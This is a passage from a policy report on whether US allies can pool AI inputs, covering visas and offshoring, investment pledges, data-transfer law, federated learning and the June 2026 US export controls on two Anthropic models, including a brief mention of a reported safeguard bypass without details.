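A company that cannot bring an engineer to America may give the job to someone abroad instead. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, measured how often this happens. Glennon matched government records of H-1B applications to confidential surveys in which American multinationals report the size and activities of their foreign subsidiaries.

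The study first compares firms that relied heavily on H-1B workers with firms that rarely hired them. In 2004 the annual visa cap for companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt the first group much more, and Glennon checked whether that group then expanded faster abroad than the second. The study also looks at years when the government held a lottery because it had too many applications. Two similar firms could get different numbers of visas by chance in those years, so a later difference in their foreign hiring is unlikely to have another cause.

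The multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa the government rejected, and the most globalised firms hired 0.9. The new jobs were mainly in India, China and Canada. Companies that do a lot of research and development responded more strongly.

Ten visa rejections led to about four extra foreign hires on average, and to nine at companies that already had large offices overseas. In the average case, firms may have hired Americans for the other six jobs or left them unfilled. The people hired abroad were not necessarily those whose visas were rejected. The study covers only multinationals, so it provides little evidence about start-ups with no office abroad. It also predates the spread of video meetings and remote work, which should make hiring abroad easier today.

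The location of new jobs matters as much to the coalition as their number. An engineer whom Microsoft hires in Vancouver instead of Seattle still counts toward the allied total, but one hired in Beijing does not, at least in a count by workplace.

Leading researchers can get better terms, such as having a company open an office where they already work. In December 2024 OpenAI recruited three researchers from Google DeepMind in Zurich and opened an office there for them. Meta hired all three the following year. Switzerland is on neither of Campbell and Doshi's lists, so counting only researchers in the listed countries would leave out some who already worked for American companies.

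Some productivity is usually lost when the work moves. A team split between California and Bengaluru shares few working hours. New staff learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, and people at a small foreign office may have less say over which experiments get computing time. In the earlier example, where country A was 50 percent more productive than country B, the loss was about 18 percent when only compute could move. No one has measured the actual loss for AI research, but it is probably much lower for a large office like DeepMind's in London than for one engineer working alone.

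Canada benefits from having the engineer in Vancouver, where they pay Canadian taxes and may later start a company. A Canadian official could reasonably prefer this to the engineer doing a more productive job in Seattle, even if the coalition's total output is a little lower.

### Limits after arrival

An engineer with a visa may still be barred from seeing some technology, because deemed-export rules treat showing it to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. A company that could send a chipmaking process to the Netherlands without a licence can generally show it to a Dutch engineer in Arizona. If sending the process to China requires a licence, the company would also need one to show it to a Chinese engineer in Arizona.

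For commercial AI, these rules therefore restrict citizens of close allies less than they restrict Chinese and Iranian researchers in American laboratories. But the limits can change quickly. In June 2026, an American order barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

Military work is harder to share. US rules require a licence to share military technology with most foreign nationals who are not permanent residents or protected persons, including those from allied countries. Since 2024, exemptions have removed the need for many of these licences for approved companies and people in Australia and Britain. The rules on security clearances are stricter still, because the United States grants clearances only to its own citizens and gives others limited access only in rare cases.

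A Canadian researcher in San Francisco may therefore help build a commercial model but be unable to work on a classified version of it. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and 400 are foreign citizens, at most 600 can work on a secret project, and fewer until all 600 have clearances. Many foreign-born researchers become American citizens, but that takes years. An ally that wants its experts to contribute to such a project will often do better to run its own part at home and share the results.

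### The raid in Georgia

The barriers for technicians led to an international incident on 4 September 2025. US immigration agents raided a battery factory that the South Korean companies Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Korean. Most of the Koreans flew home on a chartered plane a week later.

Many of them worked for LG or its suppliers and had come to install equipment and get the production lines running. American officials said they were working illegally, in many cases on short-term business visas or on the visa waiver for brief visits. No visa fitted the job well. The H-1B takes months, depends on a lottery and requires a degree. The business visa lets a foreign supplier's staff install and service machinery that the supplier has sold to an American customer, but it doesn't cover ordinary construction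 work, and the two can be hard to tell apart on a building site.

In the raid, one part of the American government detained people who knew how to start up the factories that another part was asking Korean firms to build. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the factory by at least two to three months. The company had raised its planned investment in the United States to $26 billion the previous month.

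The two governments soon agreed on a partial fix. At talks in Washington at the end of September, American officials confirmed that Korean companies could use the business visa and the visa waiver to install, service and repair equipment. The US embassy in Seoul also set up a desk to help investors with visas. These steps clarify existing rules, but South Korea still has no work-visa quota like Australia's. Versions of a bill that would create 15,000 visas a year for Korean professionals have been before Congress for more than a decade.

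The case was about batteries, but a new fab needs the same kind of crew. SK Hynix is planning a plant in Indiana to package memory for AI chips, and Samsung is building a fab in Texas. A few hundred technicians barely change a national headcount, but if they are late, a factory worth billions of dollars produces nothing. This is an extreme case of the smaller-of-two rule from the earlier model. The host country cannot train replacements in time, because the people who know a new machine best are usually those who built or ran the previous one.

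### Competing for the same people

Other governments see American restrictions as a chance to recruit. Their main routes for skilled workers differ in what they demand:

| | Main route | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Global Talent Stream | A job offer in a listed occupation or from an approved innovative firm; the target for a decision is two weeks |
| United Kingdom | Global Talent visa | An endorsement from a recognised body or a major prize; no job offer |
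| European Union | Blue Card | A job offer of at least six months, above a national salary threshold |
| Japan | J-Skip | A master's degree or ten years' experience, and a salary of at least 20 million yen for researchers and engineers |

In 2023 Canada offered 10,000 open work permits to holders of US H-1B visas, and applications filled the quota within two days. This suggests strong interest, although a permit is easy to request and not everyone who gets one will move. Canada's 2025 budget announced a new accelerated pathway for H-1B holders, as well as C$1.7 billion to attract more than 1,000 leading researchers from abroad.

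Britain's visa suits established researchers best, because it lets them change employers freely. The British government added a £54 million fund in 2025 to bring in research teams, and the European Union announced €500 million for a similar campaign called Choose Europe. National governments issue the EU's Blue Card and set its salary thresholds. Germany issued about 69,000 of the 89,000 cards granted in 2023. After a year, holders can move to another member state more easily, but they still have to apply there. Denmark and Ireland do not take part. Japan's J-Skip requires a salary far above what most young researchers in the country earn, so it does little for people starting their careers.

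*US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes technology workers choosing well-paid jobs in countries with more stable immigration laws. The effect of these moves on the coalition depends on what the workers would otherwise have done. Suppose Canada attracts 100 Indian engineers from the United States, of whom 60 would have stayed there and 40 would have returned to India after losing their jobs or visas. Canada has taken the 60 from an ally but kept the other 40 in the coalition, assuming India is not a member.

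Moves between allies can also raise or lower their combined output without changing the total number of skilled workers. A German researcher who goes from a university with few chips to a laboratory in California may get much more done. The reverse move could be just as useful if a German company has data and customers but nobody who can adapt a model for them. Canada and Britain have less compute per researcher than the United States, so if they win a bidding war for AI talent, they may have too few chips for the people they hire, unless those people can keep using American data centres.

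## Do money and data move more easily than chips and people?

Money crosses allied borders more easily than any other AI input. A pension fund in Toronto can buy shares in a Californian company in seconds, without a licence or a visa. Governments usually intervene only when a foreign investor wants influence over a sensitive business. Data could move even more easily, because a copy costs almost nothing, but privacy law and distrust of foreign courts keep much of the most valuable data within national borders.

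### Where allied savings go

Foreign investors held about $17 trillion of American shares in June 2024, according to the US Treasury. Anyone abroad with a broad index fund owns a little of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. Norway's government fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, has about half its money in the United States and owns more than 1 percent of Nvidia.

Most of these purchases don't pay for data centres. When the Norwegian fund buys Nvidia shares from another investor, the seller gets the money. An AI company gets new money from investors only when it sells new shares or borrows, and allied investors provide a good deal of that too. In February 2026 Japan's SoftBank agreed to put another $30 billion into OpenAI, which would bring its total to about $65 billion. The same month, Singapore's state investor GIC co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's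 parent, has borrowed in euros and sterling as well as dollars.

Some of this money was already in American AI. SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion in 2025, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI.

Allied savers probably finance a minority of the American AI build-out, though no official statistic measures their share. In early 2026 the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend around $650 billion that year, mainly on data centres and mostly out of their own revenue. SoftBank's total commitment to OpenAI, made over several years, is about a tenth of that.

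American money also goes abroad, but mostly into businesses that American companies control, including their foreign data centres. The Washington think tank CEPA puts American technology companies' direct investment in Europe in 2024 at $113 billion in the information sector and $29.7 billion in hardware manufacturing. It doesn't make clear whether these figures are one year's spending or the accumulated total.

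Foreign AI developers get much less. France's Mistral, the best-known European developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch company ASML. SoftBank alone committed about 15 times as much to OpenAI in February.

### Richer savers, fewer data centres

Capital can move freely and still leave some allies weaker in AI, because investors put it where they expect the highest returns. Suppose savers in country B have $100 billion and can earn 5 percent a year by financing data centres at home or 8 percent by financing them in country A. If they choose A, they earn $8 billion a year instead of $5 billion and the coalition gets more from the same savings, but the data centres are built in A rather than B.

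But the data centres are now in A. They employ A's engineers, pay taxes there and come under the authority of A's government in an emergency. B's pensions are better funded, but B has less compute.

An American developer can therefore draw on nearly all of the allies' combined capital. A German government that wants a frontier laboratory in Munich could use much less of it. It would have to persuade German savers to give up the higher return or pay them the difference, which would be $300 million a year on $10 billion at the rates in the example.

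### When governments say no

Governments worry more about foreign control of companies than about foreign investment in them. The Treasury-led Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers for national security risks. Since 2018 it can also review some minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat or access to nonpublic technical information. Purely passive investors usually face few obstacles from CFIUS.

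Governments can still reject buyers from allied countries. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump let the deal go ahead five months later, after Nippon Steel gave the American government a special share with veto rights.

European governments screen foreign investments too, and each makes its own final decision. In 2020 France stopped the American company Teledyne from buying Photonis, which makes night-vision components. GlobalWafers of Taiwan tried to buy Siltronic, a German maker of wafers for chips, for €4.35 billion, but the deal lapsed in January 2022 because the German government hadn't finished its review by the deadline. Later that year GlobalWafers announced a $5 billion wafer plant in Texas, so the capital stayed in the coalition but went to another member.

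EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a law that would require every member state to screen investments in sensitive technologies, including AI and semiconductors. This should close gaps that a Chinese buyer could use, but allied investors may also face reviews in countries that previously had none.

Governments can favour national owners without blocking a purchase. In 2024, after a data leak, Japan's communications ministry pressed the company behind Line, the country's main messaging app, to reconsider its ties to its South Korean shareholder Naver. Naver kept its stake, but the pressure caused an outcry in Seoul.

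Europe's problem is as much about scale as about borders with other allies. Europeans have plenty of savings but hold much of them in bank deposits, and a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta estimated that about €300 billion a year leaves the EU, mainly for the United States. If seven national funds had €2 billion each, and each could put no more than 5 percent of its money into one company, each could invest at most €100 million in a company. A single €14 billion fund with the same limit could invest €700 million. The seven could invest together, but a start-up would have to persuade all of them, under different tax and insolvency laws. CEPA recommends completing the EU's planned Savings and Investments Union and letting companies register once for the whole EU.

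### What Japan and South Korea promised

The largest recent pledges of capital between allies come from trade deals. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in return for lower American tariffs. AI and semiconductors are among the stated aims of both pledges.

The *Memorandum of Understanding* that Japan and the United States signed in September 2025 sets the terms for Japan's investments. A committee under the US commerce secretary draws up a list of projects, and the US president chooses from it. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It may refuse, but it would then receive a smaller share of the proceeds for a time, and the president could raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The memorandum, which isn't legally binding, covers investments made up to 19 January 2029.

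The United States and Japan split a project's cash equally until each has received a set amount, which is based on what it would take to repay Japan with interest. Any further cash goes 90 percent to the United States and 10 percent to Japan. Suppose Japan puts $1 billion into a project with a life of 20 years, and the agreed interest rate is 5 percent. In the first year, the set amount is $50 million in interest and $50 million in repayment. Leaving taxes aside, the cash divides like this:

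| Cash from the project in year one | Japan receives | United States receives |
|---|---|---|
| $120 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $300 million | $110 million | $190 million |

An ordinary lender would need the project to earn $100 million to be repaid on schedule, but Japan needs it to earn $200 million because half the cash goes to the United States from the start. Any shortfall carries over to later years, so Japan can catch up if the project does well.

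The Korean pledge protects the investor more. According to The Korea Times (2025), it consists of $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion in cash instalments, capped at $20 billion a year, so the cash would take at least ten years to arrive. According to Korea Economic Institute's *U.S., South Korea Move to Lock In Lower Tariff Rate*, South Korea can ask for changes if the payments threaten its currency, and the two countries can revise the profit split if 20 years pass without progress on repaying South Korea's principal. The shipbuilding part includes loan guarantees and ship finance, according to Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment*, so some of it may never be paid out.

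So far the sums are small:

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $550 billion | $350 billion |
| Expected cost of selected projects | About $130 billion for seven projects | $22.3 billion for the first project |
| Progress | About $11 billion in loans agreed by the end of September 2026 | $2.4 billion paid in October 2026 |

The Japanese figures come from Finance Ministry papers summarised in *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％* (春夏冬, 2026). About 96 percent of the agreed loans are for gas-fired power stations in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. Electricity is one of the main things American data centres lack, so these loans may help AI more than their label suggests. A chip plant in New York State, which could cost up to $21 billion, had no loan agreement at that point. *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that Japan's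 trade minister called the plant important for the two countries' lead in AI.

The South Korean money is for a gas plant at Encinal, Texas, that should eventually produce 6,472 megawatts for AI data centres, enough for more than 60 of the 100-megawatt sites in the Carnegie model. But the plant is not due to start until 2029 or reach full capacity until 2032 (Lee, 2026, *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*). Lawmakers in Seoul worried because no one had yet signed up to buy the electricity (Nam, 2026, *Korea's first US investment hinges on long-term power buyers*). Washington has since asked for another $7.6 billion, and South Korea has until 22 December to decide (The Korea Herald, 2026, *S. Korea reviews US request for 2nd payment for Texas energy project*).

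Projects of this size take years to build, so slow payments don't mean the pledges have failed. But Japan's Finance Ministry also thinks lending is behind schedule. The ministry has questioned a plan by the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) to support about ¥10 trillion (roughly $65 billion) of investment in the United States in the next financial year. By law, JBIC's loans and other commitments can't exceed 11 times its capital, and it may lend only when it is confident of repayment. The bank expects to have room for about ¥8 trillion more by the end of March 2027, unless the government adds capital.

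### A shared pool or a transfer?

Japanese trade negotiator Ryosei Akazawa calls the claim that Japan is handing over $550 billion "completely off the mark" (Hargreaves Lansdown, *Japan says profits from US investments in trade deal to be shared*). *From Reciprocal Tariffs to Economic Security* describes the sum as an envelope of loans and guarantees that support companies' investment decisions. Japanese suppliers get preference where feasible, and Japanese exporters keep a lower tariff.

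Akazawa also said in 2025 that he took the 90 percent American share as a sign that the United States would bear much of the cost and risk. The memorandum that followed doesn't quite support this. Under it, Japan provides the investment, while the United States intends to help with land, water, power, permits and customers where it can.

The pressure has also continued after payment began. *Korea begins US investment but trade pressure persists* (Ko, 2026) reports that President Trump threatened to double tariffs unless South Korea joined a $54 billion gas project in Alaska. A South Korean lawmaker said Washington wanted more than the original $350 billion (The Korea Herald, *US pressing Seoul to expand investment beyond promised $350 bln*, 2026). In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that had led to the deals (观察者网, *日美关税协议达成1年*, 2026), but the administration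 could still impose tariffs under other laws.

A power station in Texas is useful to the coalition even if the investor was unwilling, because an American data centre can use the electricity and allied companies may be able to rent the chips it powers. But the money isn't pooled, because the members can't all draw on it. Nothing in these deals lets South Korea call on American money for a power station near Busan. For South Korea, the payments are closer to a loan made under duress, with a lower tariff as part of the return.

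An analyst should therefore count this capital once, in the country that will spend it, and even that may overstate what the pledge adds. Citibank and JPMorgan Chase are joining JBIC in $4.61 billion of the loans, according to Jiji Press' *JBIC, 2 American Banks to Lend 4.6 B. Dollars for U.S. Projects* (2026), because the pledge requires so many dollars. So part of Japan's $550 billion is American money, and adding the full pledge to American banks' own lending would count that part twice. Some projects might also have found private investors without the deal.

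The two headline figures total $900 billion, but loans agreed and cash paid come to about $13.4 billion, or 1.5 percent. A developer that needs money this year can therefore count on only a small fraction of the total, though the share could be much higher by 2029.

The EU's trade deal involves even less control over the money. European companies were supposed to invest an additional $600 billion in the United States by 2028, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can't order them to. The deal also commits the EU to buying American chips, according to *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026). That would add to compute in Europe, but the money would go to American companies.

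### Data can be copied

A hospital in Osaka can share its records and still have them, whereas a dollar invested in Texas can't also be invested in Osaka. If three countries each have 100,000 different records and share them all, each country can use 300,000. The barrier is getting permission to share them.

Even when data moves freely between allies, adding up what each country holds can also overstate the total, because countries often hold the same data. If developers in California, Paris and Tokyo each have a copy of the same 10 trillion words of web text, the allies together have 10 trillion words, not 30 trillion.

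Borders do little to limit access to public web text. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, publishes large copies of the web that anyone can download. Copyright law differs between allies. Japan permits most AI training, the EU lets publishers opt out of commercial uses, and American courts are deciding case by case. These rules affect what developers pay and where they prefer to train more than which text they can get. Chinese developers can copy web text too, so it gives the coalition no great advantage over China.

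Industrial data are harder to get, often for reasons that have little to do with borders. TSMC would be as unwilling to give its production records to a rival in Taiwan as to one in Arizona. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given owners of connected machines a right to the data their machines produce, so a factory can share those data with an AI company of its choice. The act also requires cloud providers to protect industrial data from foreign government requests that conflict with EU law. Government records range from weather measurements, which many states publish, to tax and military files, which states may not share even between their own ministries.

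### Sending personal data to America

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the transfer of information about identifiable people. A German company that wants to train a model in Virginia on customer records needs one legal ground for using the records that way and another for sending them abroad. Fines can reach 4 percent of worldwide turnover. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers to the United States.

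Personal data moves most easily from the EU to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. These include Japan, South Korea, Britain and New Zealand, as well as Canada for commercial organisations. Australia, India, Taiwan and Singapore have no such decision, so companies there usually rely on standard contracts, and the European sender has to check that local law won't undermine the contract's protections.

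The European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework in 2023. American companies can join by promising to follow certain privacy rules, and Europeans can complain to a special American review body if they think US intelligence agencies have misused their data. The EU's top court had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework and lost in September 2025. The ruling came from the General Court, one level below Europe's highest court, though CEPA attributes it to the highest court. Latombe has appealed to the higher court, and the framework stays in force in the meantime. The General Court judged American law as it stood in 2023, before January 2025, when the Trump administration removed three members of an American privacy board that helps oversee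 the system and left the board with too few members to act. A company making a ten-year plan for a data centre can't assume the framework will last that long.

The EU is also reconsidering the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would clarify when a company may train AI on personal data. They would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that a coded record would not count as personal for a company with no realistic way to identify the person it describes. European data-protection authorities opposed the narrower definition in February 2026. The amendments need approval from the European Parliament and the member governments. A separate EU regulation adopted in 2025 should speed up the handling of cross-border complaints from April 2027, but it doesn't change the rules on data transfers.

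### Who can open the server?

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American court can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad, for example in Frankfurt. Investigators need a warrant or another legal order, and the company can object. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee American authorities would never obtain French data without France's approval.

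The act also lets friendly governments make agreements to request data directly from each other's companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU has been negotiating since 2019 without concluding one. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order alone is generally not enough to justify a data transfer, so a cloud provider can face conflicting demands from two allies.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, distinguish data localisation, which requires data to be stored inside a country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the systems that store and process it. American cloud companies can satisfy a localisation rule by building data centres in Europe, but a sovereignty rule may still exclude them.

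France has gone furthest in this direction. Its SecNumCloud certificate, which cloud providers may need to host sensitive public data, limits any single non-European shareholder to 24 percent of a provider and all of them together to 39 percent. S3NS, which the French firm Thales controls, received the certificate in December 2025 for a service that runs on Google's technology. American technology can therefore be used even where an American operator can't qualify, although S3NS still depends on Google for updates.

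EU governments have argued for years over whether a common cloud security certificate should include similar rules. Meanwhile, the European Commission launched a tender in October 2025 to buy up to €180 million of cloud services, scoring providers on criteria such as ownership, exposure to foreign law and supply chains.

The Commission's 2026 tech-sovereignty proposals would go further. They include a Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission earlier described as a way to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and give public buyers a common approach to cloud services. Until the Parliament and member governments agree on a text, public buyers follow national rules and the terms of each tender.

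Such rules can reduce usable compute as well as usable data. Suppose 100 units of compute are located in Europe and American companies operate 50 of them. A ministry that may use only European operators can process its data on at most 50 units. The ministry may think the extra security is worth the lost capacity, but an allied total that counts all 100 units overstates the compute available to the ministry.

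### One medical model, three countries

Suppose a company in Boston wants to train a model to recognise a rare childhood brain tumour on scans. Hospitals in the United States have 200 suitable cases, those in Germany have 500 and those in Japan have 300. Sharing the data would increase the number of cases available from 200 to 1,000. If the model's error falls with the square root of the number of cases, a common rule of thumb for statistical estimates, this would cut the error by about 55 percent.

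The company might be able to obtain the following:

| Hospitals in | What the company can receive | What generally stays |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Anonymous data; coded scans if the hospital has a legal ground for both the use and the transfer | Scans for which either ground is missing |
| Japan | Anonymised data from approved processors; identifiable scans, usually with consent to a transfer abroad | Coded scans that only approved users may handle |
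| United States | Scans without the identifiers that federal health privacy rules list | Identifiable scans, unless the patient agrees or an ethics board waives consent |

Truly anonymous scans could leave all three countries, but they are hard to produce. Software can reconstruct a face from a detailed scan of the head, and a rare diagnosis combined with an age and a region may identify one child. Removing enough detail to prevent this may make the scans less useful for training.

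The German hospitals can send coded scans under the Data Privacy Framework only if the recipient has joined it. A Boston company can generally join, but a non-profit American hospital usually can't, because the framework covers only organisations that certain US regulators supervise. Sending scans to that hospital would require a standard contract instead.

American rules are less strict about sending data to allies. A Justice Department rule that took effect in 2025 bars or restricts transfers of bulk health data to China and a few other countries, even if the records are anonymous. A German hospital that wanted the American scans would mainly face ordinary health privacy rules and contract terms that stop it from passing some data on to those countries.

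The European Health Data Space, an EU law that entered into force in 2025, should make health data easier to access within Europe. From March 2029, researchers can apply for permits to use many kinds of health records. They will work inside a secure computer system and take out only results that don't identify anyone. A trained model might not qualify. The EU's data-protection board warned in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract personal information from it.

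### Training on data that stays in place

The Boston company could send its model to the hospitals instead. In federated learning, every hospital trains a copy on its own scans and returns only the changes to the model's parameters. The company averages the changes, giving more weight to hospitals with more cases, and sends out the new version for another round. If the German data would raise one parameter by 0.2, the Japanese data would raise it by 0.4 and the American data would lower it by 0.1, the new version raises it by:

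(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) + (0.2 × −0.1) = 0.2

The scans never leave the hospitals. The method resembles training across distant data centres, but its purpose is to keep the data apart.

Training a shared model without moving the data can work very well. Sheller and colleagues (2020) simulated this with brain scans from ten institutions and reached 99 percent of the quality of a model trained on all the scans in one place. Pati and colleagues (2022) then used the method with 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 brain tumour patients. Their model was 33 percent better at outlining the part a surgeon would target than one trained on a small public collection. That comparison shows the benefit of reaching more patients, but not how close the model came to one trained on all the data in one place.

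Both projects had fairly similar data and partners who agreed on how to label it. If Japanese doctors outline a tumour differently from German doctors, averaging the hospitals' updates won't remove the difference, and the company can't look at the original scans to find the cause. The updates can also leak training data. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could sometimes reconstruct training images from them. Hospitals can add random noise to hide individual patients, but this makes the model less accurate, especially when a hospital has only a few cases. Lawyers may also have to decide whether an update is personal data.

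Each hospital needs enough computing power to train the model, either on site or in a cloud its government accepts. That is manageable for a model that reads scans, but not for a frontier model. Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, propose a formula for a country's control over its AI models, in which part of that control depends on data multiplied by compute. If data scores 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and compute scores 0.1, the product is 0.09. Raising compute to 0.5 raises the product to 0.45 with no new data. They assumed this relationship rather than estimating it from evidence, but it fits the hospitals' situation, in which stricter rules on moving data increase each ally's need for chips where the data are.

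## If inputs stay put, can allies use each other's AI models?

A company in Munich that uses an American AI model benefits from chips in Virginia and researchers in San Francisco without any of them crossing the Atlantic. If allies can use each other's finished models, barriers to moving chips and people matter much less, at least to those who want to use AI rather than build it. Allies usually can, but in June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of its closest allies, from two of the most capable models.

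### What a foreign user gets

Customers usually reach American frontier models over the network, by sending a request to a data centre and getting back an answer. Each answer takes some computing time, but nobody has to train the model again, so one trained model can serve many countries. When chips are scarce, though, serving more users can leave less computing time for each. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that Anthropic tightened its limits for paying users at busy times in March 2026.

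The earlier trade example, in which country A trained models and country B adapted them, depended on this kind of sharing. If A stopped sharing its models, most of B's skilled people would have nothing to adapt until they found other models.

A remote customer also never receives the model's parameters, so it has no copy to run if the developer or the developer's government ends the service.

### The June 2026 controls

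On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software against hackers.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

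On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left the requirement for Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

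Access to the more powerful model came back more slowly outside the United States:

| User | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers in any country | Fable 5 | Lost access on 12 June and regained it from 1 July |
| More than 100 American companies and institutions | Mythos 5 | Received clearance on 26 June |
| The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA | Mythos 5 | Lost access in June and was testing the model by 10 September |
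| Some early testers, including America's Cisco | An earlier preview of Mythos | Still had access on 19 June |

The American figure comes from The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the early testers. The approved American organisations waited two weeks, while ENISA waited up to three months.

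### Why the government acted

Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a serious failure of those safeguards could have given anyone with a Fable account the same abilities. The department's letter cited national security but gave no details of the threat, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

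Anthropic replied that the reported method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order denied British and Japanese users a capability that anyone could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

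Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military uses. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. AI Frontiers considers it plausible that officials wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and that export law was the tool they had.

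If the real target was Anthropic, the episode is weaker evidence of how Washington means to treat its allies, though a user in Lyon would have lost the model either way.

### Can export law reach a remote user?

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules allow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses these letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

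The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that worry, but no one had previously used these grounds to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

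The order was new in two ways. It treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model parameters. It also treated remote use as an export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the parameters stay in the data centre and only text comes back. The Bureau of Industry and Security had long held that such remote use is not an export.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that the bureau doesn't already have that power, although lawmakers sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt. The bureau's November 2026 rule on computing time was also more cautious than the June letter, because it attached the licence requirement to the chips.

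An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls before the court could rule, so the court never tested the legal theory behind the June order. A future administration could use that theory again, and an ally could not be sure that an American court would stop it in time.

### What the allies asked for

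Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this gave British users no special claim to the model.

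The European Union discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, discussed the idea at their summit in France in mid-June. The partners could have been countries or companies, and they would have used the models to strengthen their cyber defences. If France were a partner, its government could decide which hospitals and banks got access, but if the partners were companies, the American government would probably keep that choice.

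France's president, Emmanuel Macron, welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He argued that no one would buy American AI if Washington could switch it off overnight, and promised more money for French developers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it didn't "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

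None of these governments won special treatment. Fable 5 came back for everyone at once, as officials in Washington had suggested it might. In early July, after access had returned, EU and American officials were still working out what a future technology dialogue would cover and how often to meet, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

The allies may still have had some influence on the reversal. American companies wanted foreign customers, and more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the order, as DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports. But Anthropic's technical fixes and its promises to the US government explain the reversal at least as well, and they would have helped even without allied pressure.

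### Who has access now?

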